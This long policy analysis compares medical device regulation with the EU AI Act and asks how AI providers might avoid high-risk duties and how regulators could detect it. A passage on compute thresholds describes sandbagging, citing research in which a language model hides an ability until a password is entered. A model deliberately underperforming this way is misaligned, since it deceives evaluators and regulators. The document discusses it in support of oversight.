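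The Institute of Medicine's committee was unwilling to rely on low recall numbers because it could learn too little about harm from the available data. Even a low recall rate can affect many people. If 0.9% of the devices cleared in 2017 eventually had a Class I recall, that would be about 29 devices. Surgeons may implant a single popular device in tens of thousands of patients.

The equivalence test may also discourage safer designs. *FDA Deregulation Increases Safety and Innovation and Reduces Prices* (2022), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, argues that manufacturers often avoid the latest technology because it could threaten their claim of equivalence. If so, the test can impede improvements as well as being too lax about old risks.

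The case for fast review is therefore strong for minor variations and much weaker for implants used in a new part of the body. Congress could stop firms from citing products that were withdrawn because of a dangerous design without losing any of the benefits, and still leave most catheters on the lighter review route.

### What happened when the FDA lowered a device's class?

In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2025) tested whether injuries rise after the FDA moves a type of device to a lower, more lightly regulated class, using reclassifications from 1980 to 2015. Twelve device types, including daily-wear soft contact lenses, went from Class III to Class II on the FDA's own initiative. A larger group, including ventilator tubing, went from Class II to Class I.

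Rogers compared changes in patents, new firms, prices and reports of serious injuries for these device types with changes for similar types that were not reclassified at the time. Extended-wear lenses were one comparison for daily-wear lenses. The reclassified types and their comparisons had followed similar trends beforehand, so a later difference was more likely to be due to the change of class.

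| Outcome | Class III to Class II | Class II to Class I |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | Up by at least 140% | Up 62%, but not statistically significant in the preferred comparison |
| New firms | Up 600% among firms submitting devices | Up 72% among firms filing patents |
| Price of related procedures | No clear change | Down 32% |
| Serious injuries | No consistent change, though hospitalisations may have risen | Hospitalisations down 61–71% |

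The 600% increase was from a low base of one new firm per device type every ten years. Still, the gains in innovation were large, and small firms and firms with little experience of the FDA gained most. This is some of the evidence the Institute of Medicine could not find in 2011.

Rogers attributes the improved safety of devices moved to Class I mainly to lawsuits. In the 1990s, firms that complied with the rules for Class II devices often had substantial protection from injury claims. If the FDA moved their product to Class I, they lost this protection and had more reason to prevent injuries. Safety improved more at large firms, which could afford to pay damages, than at small ones, which could escape them through bankruptcy. When the FDA deregulated another group of devices in 2015, their makers had no such protection to lose, and Rogers found no improvement in safety.

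Many makers of Class II devices now have much less legal protection than they did then, so a move to Class I today would probably resemble the 2015 case, with lighter rules and roughly unchanged safety. That is still a good result, but it does not suggest that deregulation by itself makes products safer.

The evidence on moves from Class III to Class II is less reassuring. It covers only 12 device types. Rogers's preferred comparison suggests a rise in hospitalisations large enough to matter, but the rise could be due to chance or to greater use of the devices. Rogers could link only three of the types to insurance records of procedures, too few to calculate injuries per use.

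The age of the technology also seems to matter. Rogers estimates that moving a device type from Class III to Class II makes it less safe if the type is less than about 30 years old. For a move from Class II to Class I, the threshold is about 63 years. These thresholds are rough, and with another measure of injuries the link with age was not statistically significant at the 5% level. But if the thresholds are approximately right, most kinds of AI software are too new to move to a lighter class without risking safety.

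The study is good evidence that a lower tier does not always mean more harm, but it is weaker evidence about tier avoidance. The FDA chose these device types partly because their records suggested lower risk, and it lowered the class for every manufacturer. A firm that avoids a tier, by contrast, may do so because its product would have trouble passing the stricter review.

### Europe raises the class of medical software

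The European reform followed a fraud by Poly Implant Prothèse, a French company that filled breast implants with industrial silicone not approved for medical use. By the time French officials stopped the sales in 2010, surgeons had given the implants to hundreds of thousands of women around the world. The implants were already in Class III, the highest class, and a German notified body had certified the company's quality system. Reclassifying the implants could not have prevented the fraud, though unannounced inspections might have exposed it.

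The EU's Medical Devices Regulation, adopted in 2017, introduced unannounced inspections, stricter supervision of notified bodies and tougher requirements for clinical evidence. In a change unrelated to the scandal, its Rule 11 also moved much medical software, including symptom checkers like Babylon's, from self-certified Class I to classes that require assessment by a notified body.

There were too few notified bodies to assess devices under the stricter rules. Each had to requalify, and only about 20 had done so when the regulation began to apply in May 2021. By October 2022, notified bodies had received about 8,000 applications and issued about 2,000 certificates. Hospitals risked losing useful devices because notified bodies did not have time to check them.

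Lawmakers postponed the requirements several times:

- In December 2019 they gave many Class I products that were due to move up, including software, until May 2024 to get a certificate.
- In April 2020 they delayed the whole regulation by a year because of the pandemic.
- In March 2023 they gave older devices until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on risk, if their makers had applied to a notified body in time.

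An app that its maker certified as Class I before May 2021 may stay on sale without a notified body's certificate until the end of 2028 if the maker meets the application deadlines and does not significantly change the app's design or purpose.

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed revising Rule 11 so that software would generally start in Class I and move to a higher class depending on how serious the patient's situation is. If the revision becomes law before 2029, some apps could return to Class I before a notified body has ever certified them. The EU would then have dropped the higher class for these apps before learning whether it made them safer.

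The case for a narrower rule is reasonable, because Rule 11 can require outside review of an app whose mistakes would do little harm. But the proposed test gives firms another reason to claim only modest uses for their products. The maker of a skin app could say it is for mild rashes, even if many users will photograph moles that might be cancerous.

### Moving products out of the AI Act's direct reach

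The Commission's December 2025 proposal would also move medical devices from Section A to Section B of Annex I of the AI Act. For products in Section A, the Act's high-risk duties are due to apply directly. For products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, most of those duties apply only if the EU writes them into the rules for that kind of product.

Kolfschooten and colleagues conclude that the proposed reforms would keep AI medical devices high-risk in name but remove most of the safeguards attached to that label, including the Act's rules on data governance and human oversight. The European Parliament briefing *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026) reports that the Standing Committee of European Doctors gave a similar warning about revising device law.

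Manufacturers have a fair complaint about duplication. Device law already requires risk management, clinical evidence and monitoring after sale, and a firm gains little from documenting the same test twice. But device law does not cover everything in the AI Act, so whether patients lose protection depends on how many of the missing requirements the EU adds to it.

The European Parliament and Council already moved machinery to Section B in their July 2026 amendments, after pressure from industry and the German government. Business groups had argued that AI rules for products already covered by safety laws belonged in those laws.

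EDRi objects that machinery law focuses on physical safety and was not designed for biased or intrusive systems. For example, a controller that sets the speed of an assembly line may also record which workers fall behind. Some protection remains after the change, because the AI Act separately lists systems that monitor and evaluate workers as high-risk. But a provider could deny that evaluating workers was part of the controller's purpose.

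Neither change is tier avoidance, because lawmakers openly moved or proposed to move the boundary. Moving the boundary can still save manufacturers more than any clever description of a single product. Lobbying for a lighter tier for a whole industry is also much less risky than misclassifying one device.

### How similar are the delays in device law and the AI Act?

The AI Act's high-risk duties now start up to 16 months later than planned. In both device law and the AI Act, lawmakers set a deadline before the organisations that were needed to apply the law were ready.

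| | Medical Devices Regulation | AI Act's high-risk duties |
|---|---|---|
| Main cause of delay | Too few notified bodies, then the pandemic | Late standards and slow appointment of authorities and assessment bodies |
| New products | Had to comply from May 2021 | Need not comply until December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Rules in the meantime | Older device laws | General laws, such as those on data protection and discrimination |
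| Products already on sale | Extra time ends in 2027 or 2028 | Most may stay exempt until their design changes significantly |

Under both laws, firms benefit from leaving older products largely unchanged. In both cases, lawmakers also reopened the rules themselves while the delays were still running. EDRi fears that companies will learn to treat the period before a law applies as a second chance to weaken it. The changes to machinery rules give that fear some support, although late standards were a real problem and not just an excuse.

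The extended deadlines for medical devices left people better protected than the AI Act's delay does. A pacemaker sold under those deadlines still had a certificate under the older device law, but a company selling software that ranks job applicants has no earlier version of the high-risk duties to follow. The AI Act's delay also applies to new products, whereas new medical devices had to meet the 2017 regulation once it took effect.

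The shortage of notified bodies that delayed medical devices is also unlikely to cause similar delays for most uses listed in Annex III. Providers that assess their own hiring or credit software won't have to wait for a certificate, though they may struggle to work out what compliance means without finished standards. Such delays are more likely for AI in regulated products that need an outside assessment.

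Lawmakers also had different evidence for the two delays. In 2023 they could count the device certificates about to expire and the applications still pending. For the AI Act, the Commission relied more on forecasts. It estimated that later deadlines for the high-risk duties would save businesses €68 million to €204 million, but it did not carry out a separate impact assessment, as Niestadt notes.

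The machinery change also differs from the reclassifications that Rogers studied. The FDA lowered the class of device types that had been in use for years and had a record of injuries. European lawmakers changed the rules for AI in machinery before the high-risk duties had applied to any machine, so researchers won't be able to compare the results with an earlier period under those duties.

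## Which kinds of avoidance should regulators expect, and how could they detect them?

Nobody can yet count the providers that avoid the AI Act's high-risk duties, because those duties don't start until December 2027. But the device record and the money at stake suggest where regulators should look. They should expect many providers to claim only modest uses for a broad product and leave customers to use it for more. The hardest providers to catch will be those that decide, without telling anyone, that their product is not on the Annex III list.

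### Scope, exemptions and categories

Yew and colleagues sort avoidance by the part of a law that a firm exploits. The firm can argue that its product is outside the law's scope, that an exemption covers it, or that it belongs in a category with fewer duties. As of 2025, they had found little documented avoidance under the AI Act, so most of their evidence comes from other industries.

| What the firm exploits | Precedent | Possible version under the AI Act |
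|---|---|---|
| Scope | When the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers altered plants with radiation and chemicals instead | A provider has a person relay the software's advice and argues that no AI system produced it |
| Exemption | Japan killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for scientific research | A company labels commercial development as research |
| Category | Chrysler gave a 2001 car dimensions that made it a "light truck" under American environmental rules | A company sells an education system as a general-purpose model |

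These precedents show that firms will redesign a product or rename an activity to come under a lighter rule. They don't show how often firms do this, because Yew and colleagues chose them as illustrations. Some attempts fail. When Google argued that an Illinois law on biometric privacy did not apply to processing on its remote servers, the court refused to dismiss the case.

Most of the exemptions would not help a provider that wants to stay out of the high-risk tier. The open-source exemption doesn't cover high-risk systems. The research exemption requires research to be the system's sole purpose, which a company could hardly claim once schools or banks were paying for it.

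A provider has a little more chance of success arguing that its system is out of scope. Schnitzer and colleagues note that the Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition of an AI system count machine learning as AI. But the guidelines exclude some systems with a "limited capacity" to analyse patterns, and don't define how limited that capacity must be. The maker of a simple scoring program might try to qualify for this exclusion. Most avoidance will probably involve categories, though, since a provider can often change its system's category by rewriting a description.

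### When does avoidance pay?

Suppose that complying costs a provider C. If it avoids the duties and is caught, it must comply after all and also pay a penalty F. With a probability p of being caught, avoidance costs p × (C + F) on average. Avoidance therefore saves the provider money on average only if p is below C/(C + F).

The table assumes that compliance costs €40,000.

| Penalty the provider expects if caught | Detection chance above which avoidance stops paying |
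|---|---|
| €60,000 | 40% |
| €200,000 | 17% |
| €2 million | 2% |
| €15 million | 0.3% |

The last row uses the Act's maximum fine for breaching high-risk duties, and the first shows what the maximum might be for a start-up. A small company can be fined at most €15 million or 3% of its turnover, whichever is lower, so a company with sales of €2 million risks at most €60,000. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council extended this protection to somewhat larger firms. The rule is humane, since a €15 million fine would close most start-ups. But the Act deters start-ups without an existing quality system least, because their maximum fines are low and they have the strongest motive to avoid the tier.

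The maximum fine also overstates the expected penalty for larger providers, because a provider that corrects its system on time pays a fine under Article 80 only if the authority proves that it meant to get around the rules. If the authority could prove this in one case out of ten, a €2 million fine would cost a caught provider €200,000 on average, and the break-even chance of detection would rise from 2% back to 17%. If the authority could never prove intent, a provider that always corrected its systems on time would lose nothing by waiting to be caught. Evidence of intent therefore matters about as much as the number of inspections.

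New York City's hiring law is an extreme case. If a bias audit costs $5,000, and an employer caught without one must pay for the audit plus a first fine of $500, skipping the audit saves money on average unless the chance of being caught is more than 91%.

The model leaves out several consequences that make avoidance less attractive. Someone harmed by the system may sue, and a newspaper may report the misclassification. A bank or hospital may refuse to buy a product that lacks the high-risk paperwork, and for many providers the demands of large customers may matter more than any fine. For systems it supervises, the Commission's AI Office can also recover the cost of its investigation and charge a penalty for each day that a company resists.

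Other omissions from the model favour the provider. A company caught in 2031 has kept its €40,000 since 2028, and its founders may have sold the company by then. The model also assumes that the provider knows which tier is right. If a provider thinks there is an even chance that its product belongs in the lighter tier, it expects only half of all inspections to go against it, and the inspection rate needed to deter it doubles from 17% to 33%. The same doubt leads cautious firms to pay for compliance they don't need.

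### Four forecasts for the end of 2029

By the end of 2029 the duties for Annex III systems will have applied for about two years, long enough to test some predictions. The confidence levels below are subjective judgements.

| Route | Forecast | Confidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | At least 10% of the systems registered under the Article 6(3) filter should have been classed as high-risk | 80% | An independent audit of a random sample finds clearly less than 10% |
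| Stated purpose | Of the schools and employers that use AI to grade students or rank applicants, at least a quarter use a product that its provider does not offer for that purpose | 85% | A representative survey finds clearly less than a quarter |
| Later changes | Most providers that replace the model underneath a high-risk system have neither a new conformity assessment nor an earlier plan that covers the switch | 60% | Inspections of version histories find one or the other in most cases |
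| Inherited status | Fewer than 10% of the written assessments behind exemptions rely mainly on another company's product | 80% | The same random audit finds clearly more than 10% |

The medical device record only weakly supports the forecast about self-assessment. Theranos and Babylon show that a product can stay in the lowest class for years, but two cases are too few to estimate an error rate. The evidence from AI itself is better. German researchers could not classify many of the systems they examined under the draft Act, and New York's auditors found far more potential violations than the city had. Many providers may also overlook the rule that a system which profiles people can never use the filter. The main reason to doubt the forecast is that registering makes inspection more likely, so the companies that register may be the careful ones.

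The forecast about stated purpose has the best support. Firms obtained clearance to sell stents for bile ducts, and doctors put them in arteries for years. A modest description of a product's purpose takes almost no effort and is often lawful. If a provider also clearly rules out turning its system into a high-risk one, it will not have to help customers who do so anyway. General-purpose assistants are already in offices and schools, where a teacher can paste in an essay without buying anything new. A survey that confirmed the forecast would show that the high-risk duties were not being applied to these uses, but not that providers had planned this.

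The incentives around later changes to an AI system resemble those behind the device industry's letters to file. Yew and colleagues add that a customer might alter a system with written prompts rather than further training, even when the effect is the same, so that it can deny having made a substantial modification. Confidence in this prediction is lower because model suppliers often retire old versions, which may force providers to develop a retesting routine. Large buyers may also insist on one.

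The AI Act should be less open than device law to avoidance through inherited status, because it doesn't reward a firm, as American device law does, for showing that its product resembles an older one. The Act's nearest equivalent is its exemption for systems already on sale, which competitors can't inherit. Developers will therefore probably rush to launch systems in the autumn of 2027, though this will be hard to confirm because exempt products don't have to be in the EU database. The Act could still lose its advantage over device law if national authorities start to accept the argument that a rival's similar tool went unchallenged.

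### Where medical devices are a poor guide

FDA staff read every 510(k) submission before the device goes on sale, but most Annex III systems will get no outside review. The hip implants and meshes reached the market despite FDA review, so mistakes may be more common without a reviewer. Class I devices that are exempt from review would make a better comparison, but researchers have studied them much less, partly because their makers file so little.

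AI products also change faster than medical devices. A provider can update a hiring tool every week, while a hip implant's design may stay the same for years. The version that rejected a complainant may no longer exist by the time an official examines the tool. Fast updates do help the authorities in one way, because a provider can correct every copy of its software within days, while surgeons have to replace faulty hips one at a time.

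The biggest difference is how harm becomes visible. A patient with a failing hip implant is in pain, the surgeon sees the damage, and the operation is recorded in a joint registry. An applicant ranked too low by a hiring program gets the same rejection as every other rejected applicant. Even a very unfair hiring tool might never cause anything like a recall unless somebody compared its results for different groups. Few reported incidents in 2029 would therefore be poor evidence that providers had classified such tools correctly.

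### Staying under a number

The Act uses a numeric threshold for general-purpose AI models. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", and the provider must then assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. Device classes have no such threshold, so the device record can't help predict how firms will behave near one. Companies in other areas of regulation do stay just below such thresholds. Many French firms, for example, stop at 49 employees because extra labour duties begin at 50.

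*Beyond Training* (2026) summarises work by Pistillo and Villalobos, who list four ways a developer could stay under the compute threshold: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, expanding a model that has already been trained, and letting the finished model do more computation each time it answers. The last is attractive because the threshold counts only training compute, as did the 10^26 threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked.

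Yew and colleagues add distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one's output, and training spread over so many machines that the total computation is hard to add up. The Act's recitals partly address distillation by counting the computation used to generate synthetic training data.

Very little is known about what developers do near the EU's compute threshold. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, was trained with about 3×10^24 operations, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). That is less than a third of the threshold, yet the model was near the state of the art in August 2025. This shows that a strong model can stay below the threshold, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek was trying to avoid European duties. The company had other reasons to use less compute, since its access to advanced chips was limited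 and every developer would like to cut training costs.

Regulators could look for a suspicious number of models trained with just under 10^25 floating-point operations, but by mid-2025 only 50 to 100 models had used even a tenth of that amount, which is too few for a pattern to stand out clearly. Developers' reported figures are also hard to trust. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), none of the EU, the United States or Britain has an independent technical way to verify them. No published study seems to have documented a developer trimming a training run to stay under a threshold, but it isn't clear how anyone would have detected this.

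Staying under the compute threshold doesn't guarantee lighter treatment, because the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk whatever its training compute (Marcelin, 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a European Parliament note). A developer near the threshold might then be tempted to make its model look less capable. One way is to report only the tests on which the model does unimpressively, which Yew and colleagues call "benchmark shopping". Another is "sandbagging", or making the model underperform on purpose. Van der Weij and colleagues have shown that a developer can make a language model hide an ability until someone enters a password, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars cut their emissions only during official tests.

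The leading companies' flagship models are probably too far above 10^25 training operations, and too obviously capable, for avoidance to work. Avoidance would make more sense for cheaper models from smaller developers. There is too little evidence to estimate its likelihood as a percentage.

### Five ways to check

A random audit would test the forecasts about self-assessment and inherited status together. An authority could draw 300 systems from those registered under the filter, request each provider's written assessment and compare it with the product. If each system took three working days, four or five people could finish within a year, and the estimated error rate would be accurate to within about three percentage points. The sample must be random because complaints lead officials only to products that people already know about. An authority can request the written assessments without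 suspecting anyone, although it needs "sufficient reason" to open a formal evaluation. The audit would miss providers that never registered.

An authority could look for those providers by counting registrations in each sector. Suppose 400 hiring tools are on sale in the EU, and the database lists 60 as high-risk and 40 as exempt. The other 300 are missing from the database. Some will be older products with an exemption, and some will do nothing that Annex III covers, but officials could use the gap to decide which sector to examine first. An analyst could do the count in a few weeks, but establishing how many tools are on sale would be difficult because nobody keeps a full list. The count also wouldn't show which providers are in the wrong.

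Officials, journalists or competitors can test the forecast about stated purpose by comparing what providers file with how they market their systems. The public database includes each exempted system's intended purpose, which can be checked against the provider's website, customer stories and bids for public contracts. A language model could read thousands of pages for very little money and flag mismatches for a person to check. But providers will learn to remove revealing claims from their websites, and may make the most revealing ones only in private sales calls. An official who asks for a product demonstration, as any school could, would hear some of them.

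Incident reports could help authorities detect changes made after assessment if each report recorded the system's declared tier and exact version. An authority could then check whether the version that caused harm was the one the provider had assessed. Investigating each case would take much more work than adding two fields to a form. The Act also requires providers to report serious incidents only for high-risk systems, so a provider that has wrongly put its system in the lighter tier has no such duty. Authorities would have to learn about those cases from customers, courts and complaints.

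None of these methods is good at revealing why a provider chose a tier, and whether Article 80 allows a fine depends on that reason. An employee who saw internal emails about the choice could reveal it. The Act extends the EU's whistleblower law to people who report breaches of the Act. That law also protects people who report conduct that appears to comply with a rule but defeats its purpose, which describes tier avoidance quite well. Protecting whistleblowers costs the public little beyond a secure reporting channel and staff to follow up the reports. But in a start-up with six employees, the founder can guess who made the report, and a legal right to compensation may do little to reassure that employee.

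### Who has the power and the staff?

Which authority supervises an AI system depends partly on who made the underlying model. The AI Office supervises a hiring tool if the company that sells it also trained the model inside it, but a national authority supervises the same tool if a start-up builds it on another company's model. National authorities also supervise AI in several fields regardless of who made the model, including regulated products, critical infrastructure and the courts.

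The AI Office has strong powers on paper. Under the July 2026 amendments, it can enter a company's premises, copy records, question staff and demand access to the AI system. A national authority that suspects a company the AI Office supervises can ask the Office to act, and the Office must answer within four months.

A shortage of staff makes detection difficult. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission's unit for evaluating models had 36 people. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to restrict a general-purpose model's access to the market and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit is likely to be busy with the largest models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission was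 asking OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents. Checking whether a CV tool really performs a "preparatory task" will probably seem less urgent.

Uuk also describes an open letter from that month whose signatories complain that the Act's most demanding duties for advanced models rest on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results. That would help with the 10^25 threshold but not with Annex III, where the missing skill is knowing how employers, schools and banks use software.

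National authorities are even less ready. Member states had to appoint theirs by August 2025. As of 17 June 2026, the Future of Life Institute counted nine that had designated both kinds of authority the Act requires, twelve that had done so partly, and six, including Austria, Belgium and Greece, that had appointed none. Germany and France were still waiting for legislation. Some countries will have caught up since, and the duties do not begin until December 2027. But an appointment only names an authority and gives it legal powers. Ireland, for example, chose 15 existing bodies that already had other work.

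All 27 member states have named bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality and data-protection authorities. These bodies are the most likely to hear from someone treated unfairly because of a hiring tool. Under the amended Article 77, however, they get a provider's AI Act documents through the market surveillance authority, not directly from the provider. In a country that hasn't appointed a market surveillance authority, they can use only the powers that other laws give them.

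For now, the most realistic checks are comparing developers' filings with their marketing and counting registrations, because university researchers and campaign groups can do both without legal powers. A random audit would be more useful and need only a handful of people, but it requires an established authority with staff to spare. If the member states ran one audit jointly, the smaller ones would not each need to hire a team.

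### Do the forecasts hold in the United States?

They should hold fairly well for state laws about automated decisions. Colorado's 2024 AI law, which legislators later postponed, was written to cover systems that are a "substantial factor" in decisions such as hiring. Developers and employers would have judged for themselves whether a system counted. Yew and colleagues report that Workday, which sells recruiting software, has proposed policies that apply only when AI is a "controlling" factor. An employer could escape that test by having a manager consider the score alongside a few other factors, much as employers can in New York City.

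California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses thresholds for training compute and revenue instead, so a developer gains nothing by describing its model modestly. The law covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. It counts later fine-tuning towards the compute total and includes the revenue of affiliated companies, which blocks two obvious ways of staying under the limits. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes the lighter burden below 10^26 as a key advantage of such thresholds. That lighter burden helps small developers, but it might also lead a larger one to stop just short of the threshold.

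In early December 2026, Congress was considering three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, describes all three. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release, which is closer to premarket approval for a pacemaker than to anything in Annex III. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies.

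The forecast about self-assessment would not apply to models that had to pass such a review. Developers would have more reason to argue about whether a model is covered and when an update becomes a new model. Makers of defibrillator leads won approval for redesigned products as changes to ones approved years earlier, and an AI developer facing months of review would have the same motive. If reviews became slow, developers would probably also seek approval for new models on the grounds that they resemble old ones, as the 510(k) route allows for devices. Congress could limit both problems by requiring developers to compare each update with the version the regulator last examined, as device makers must.
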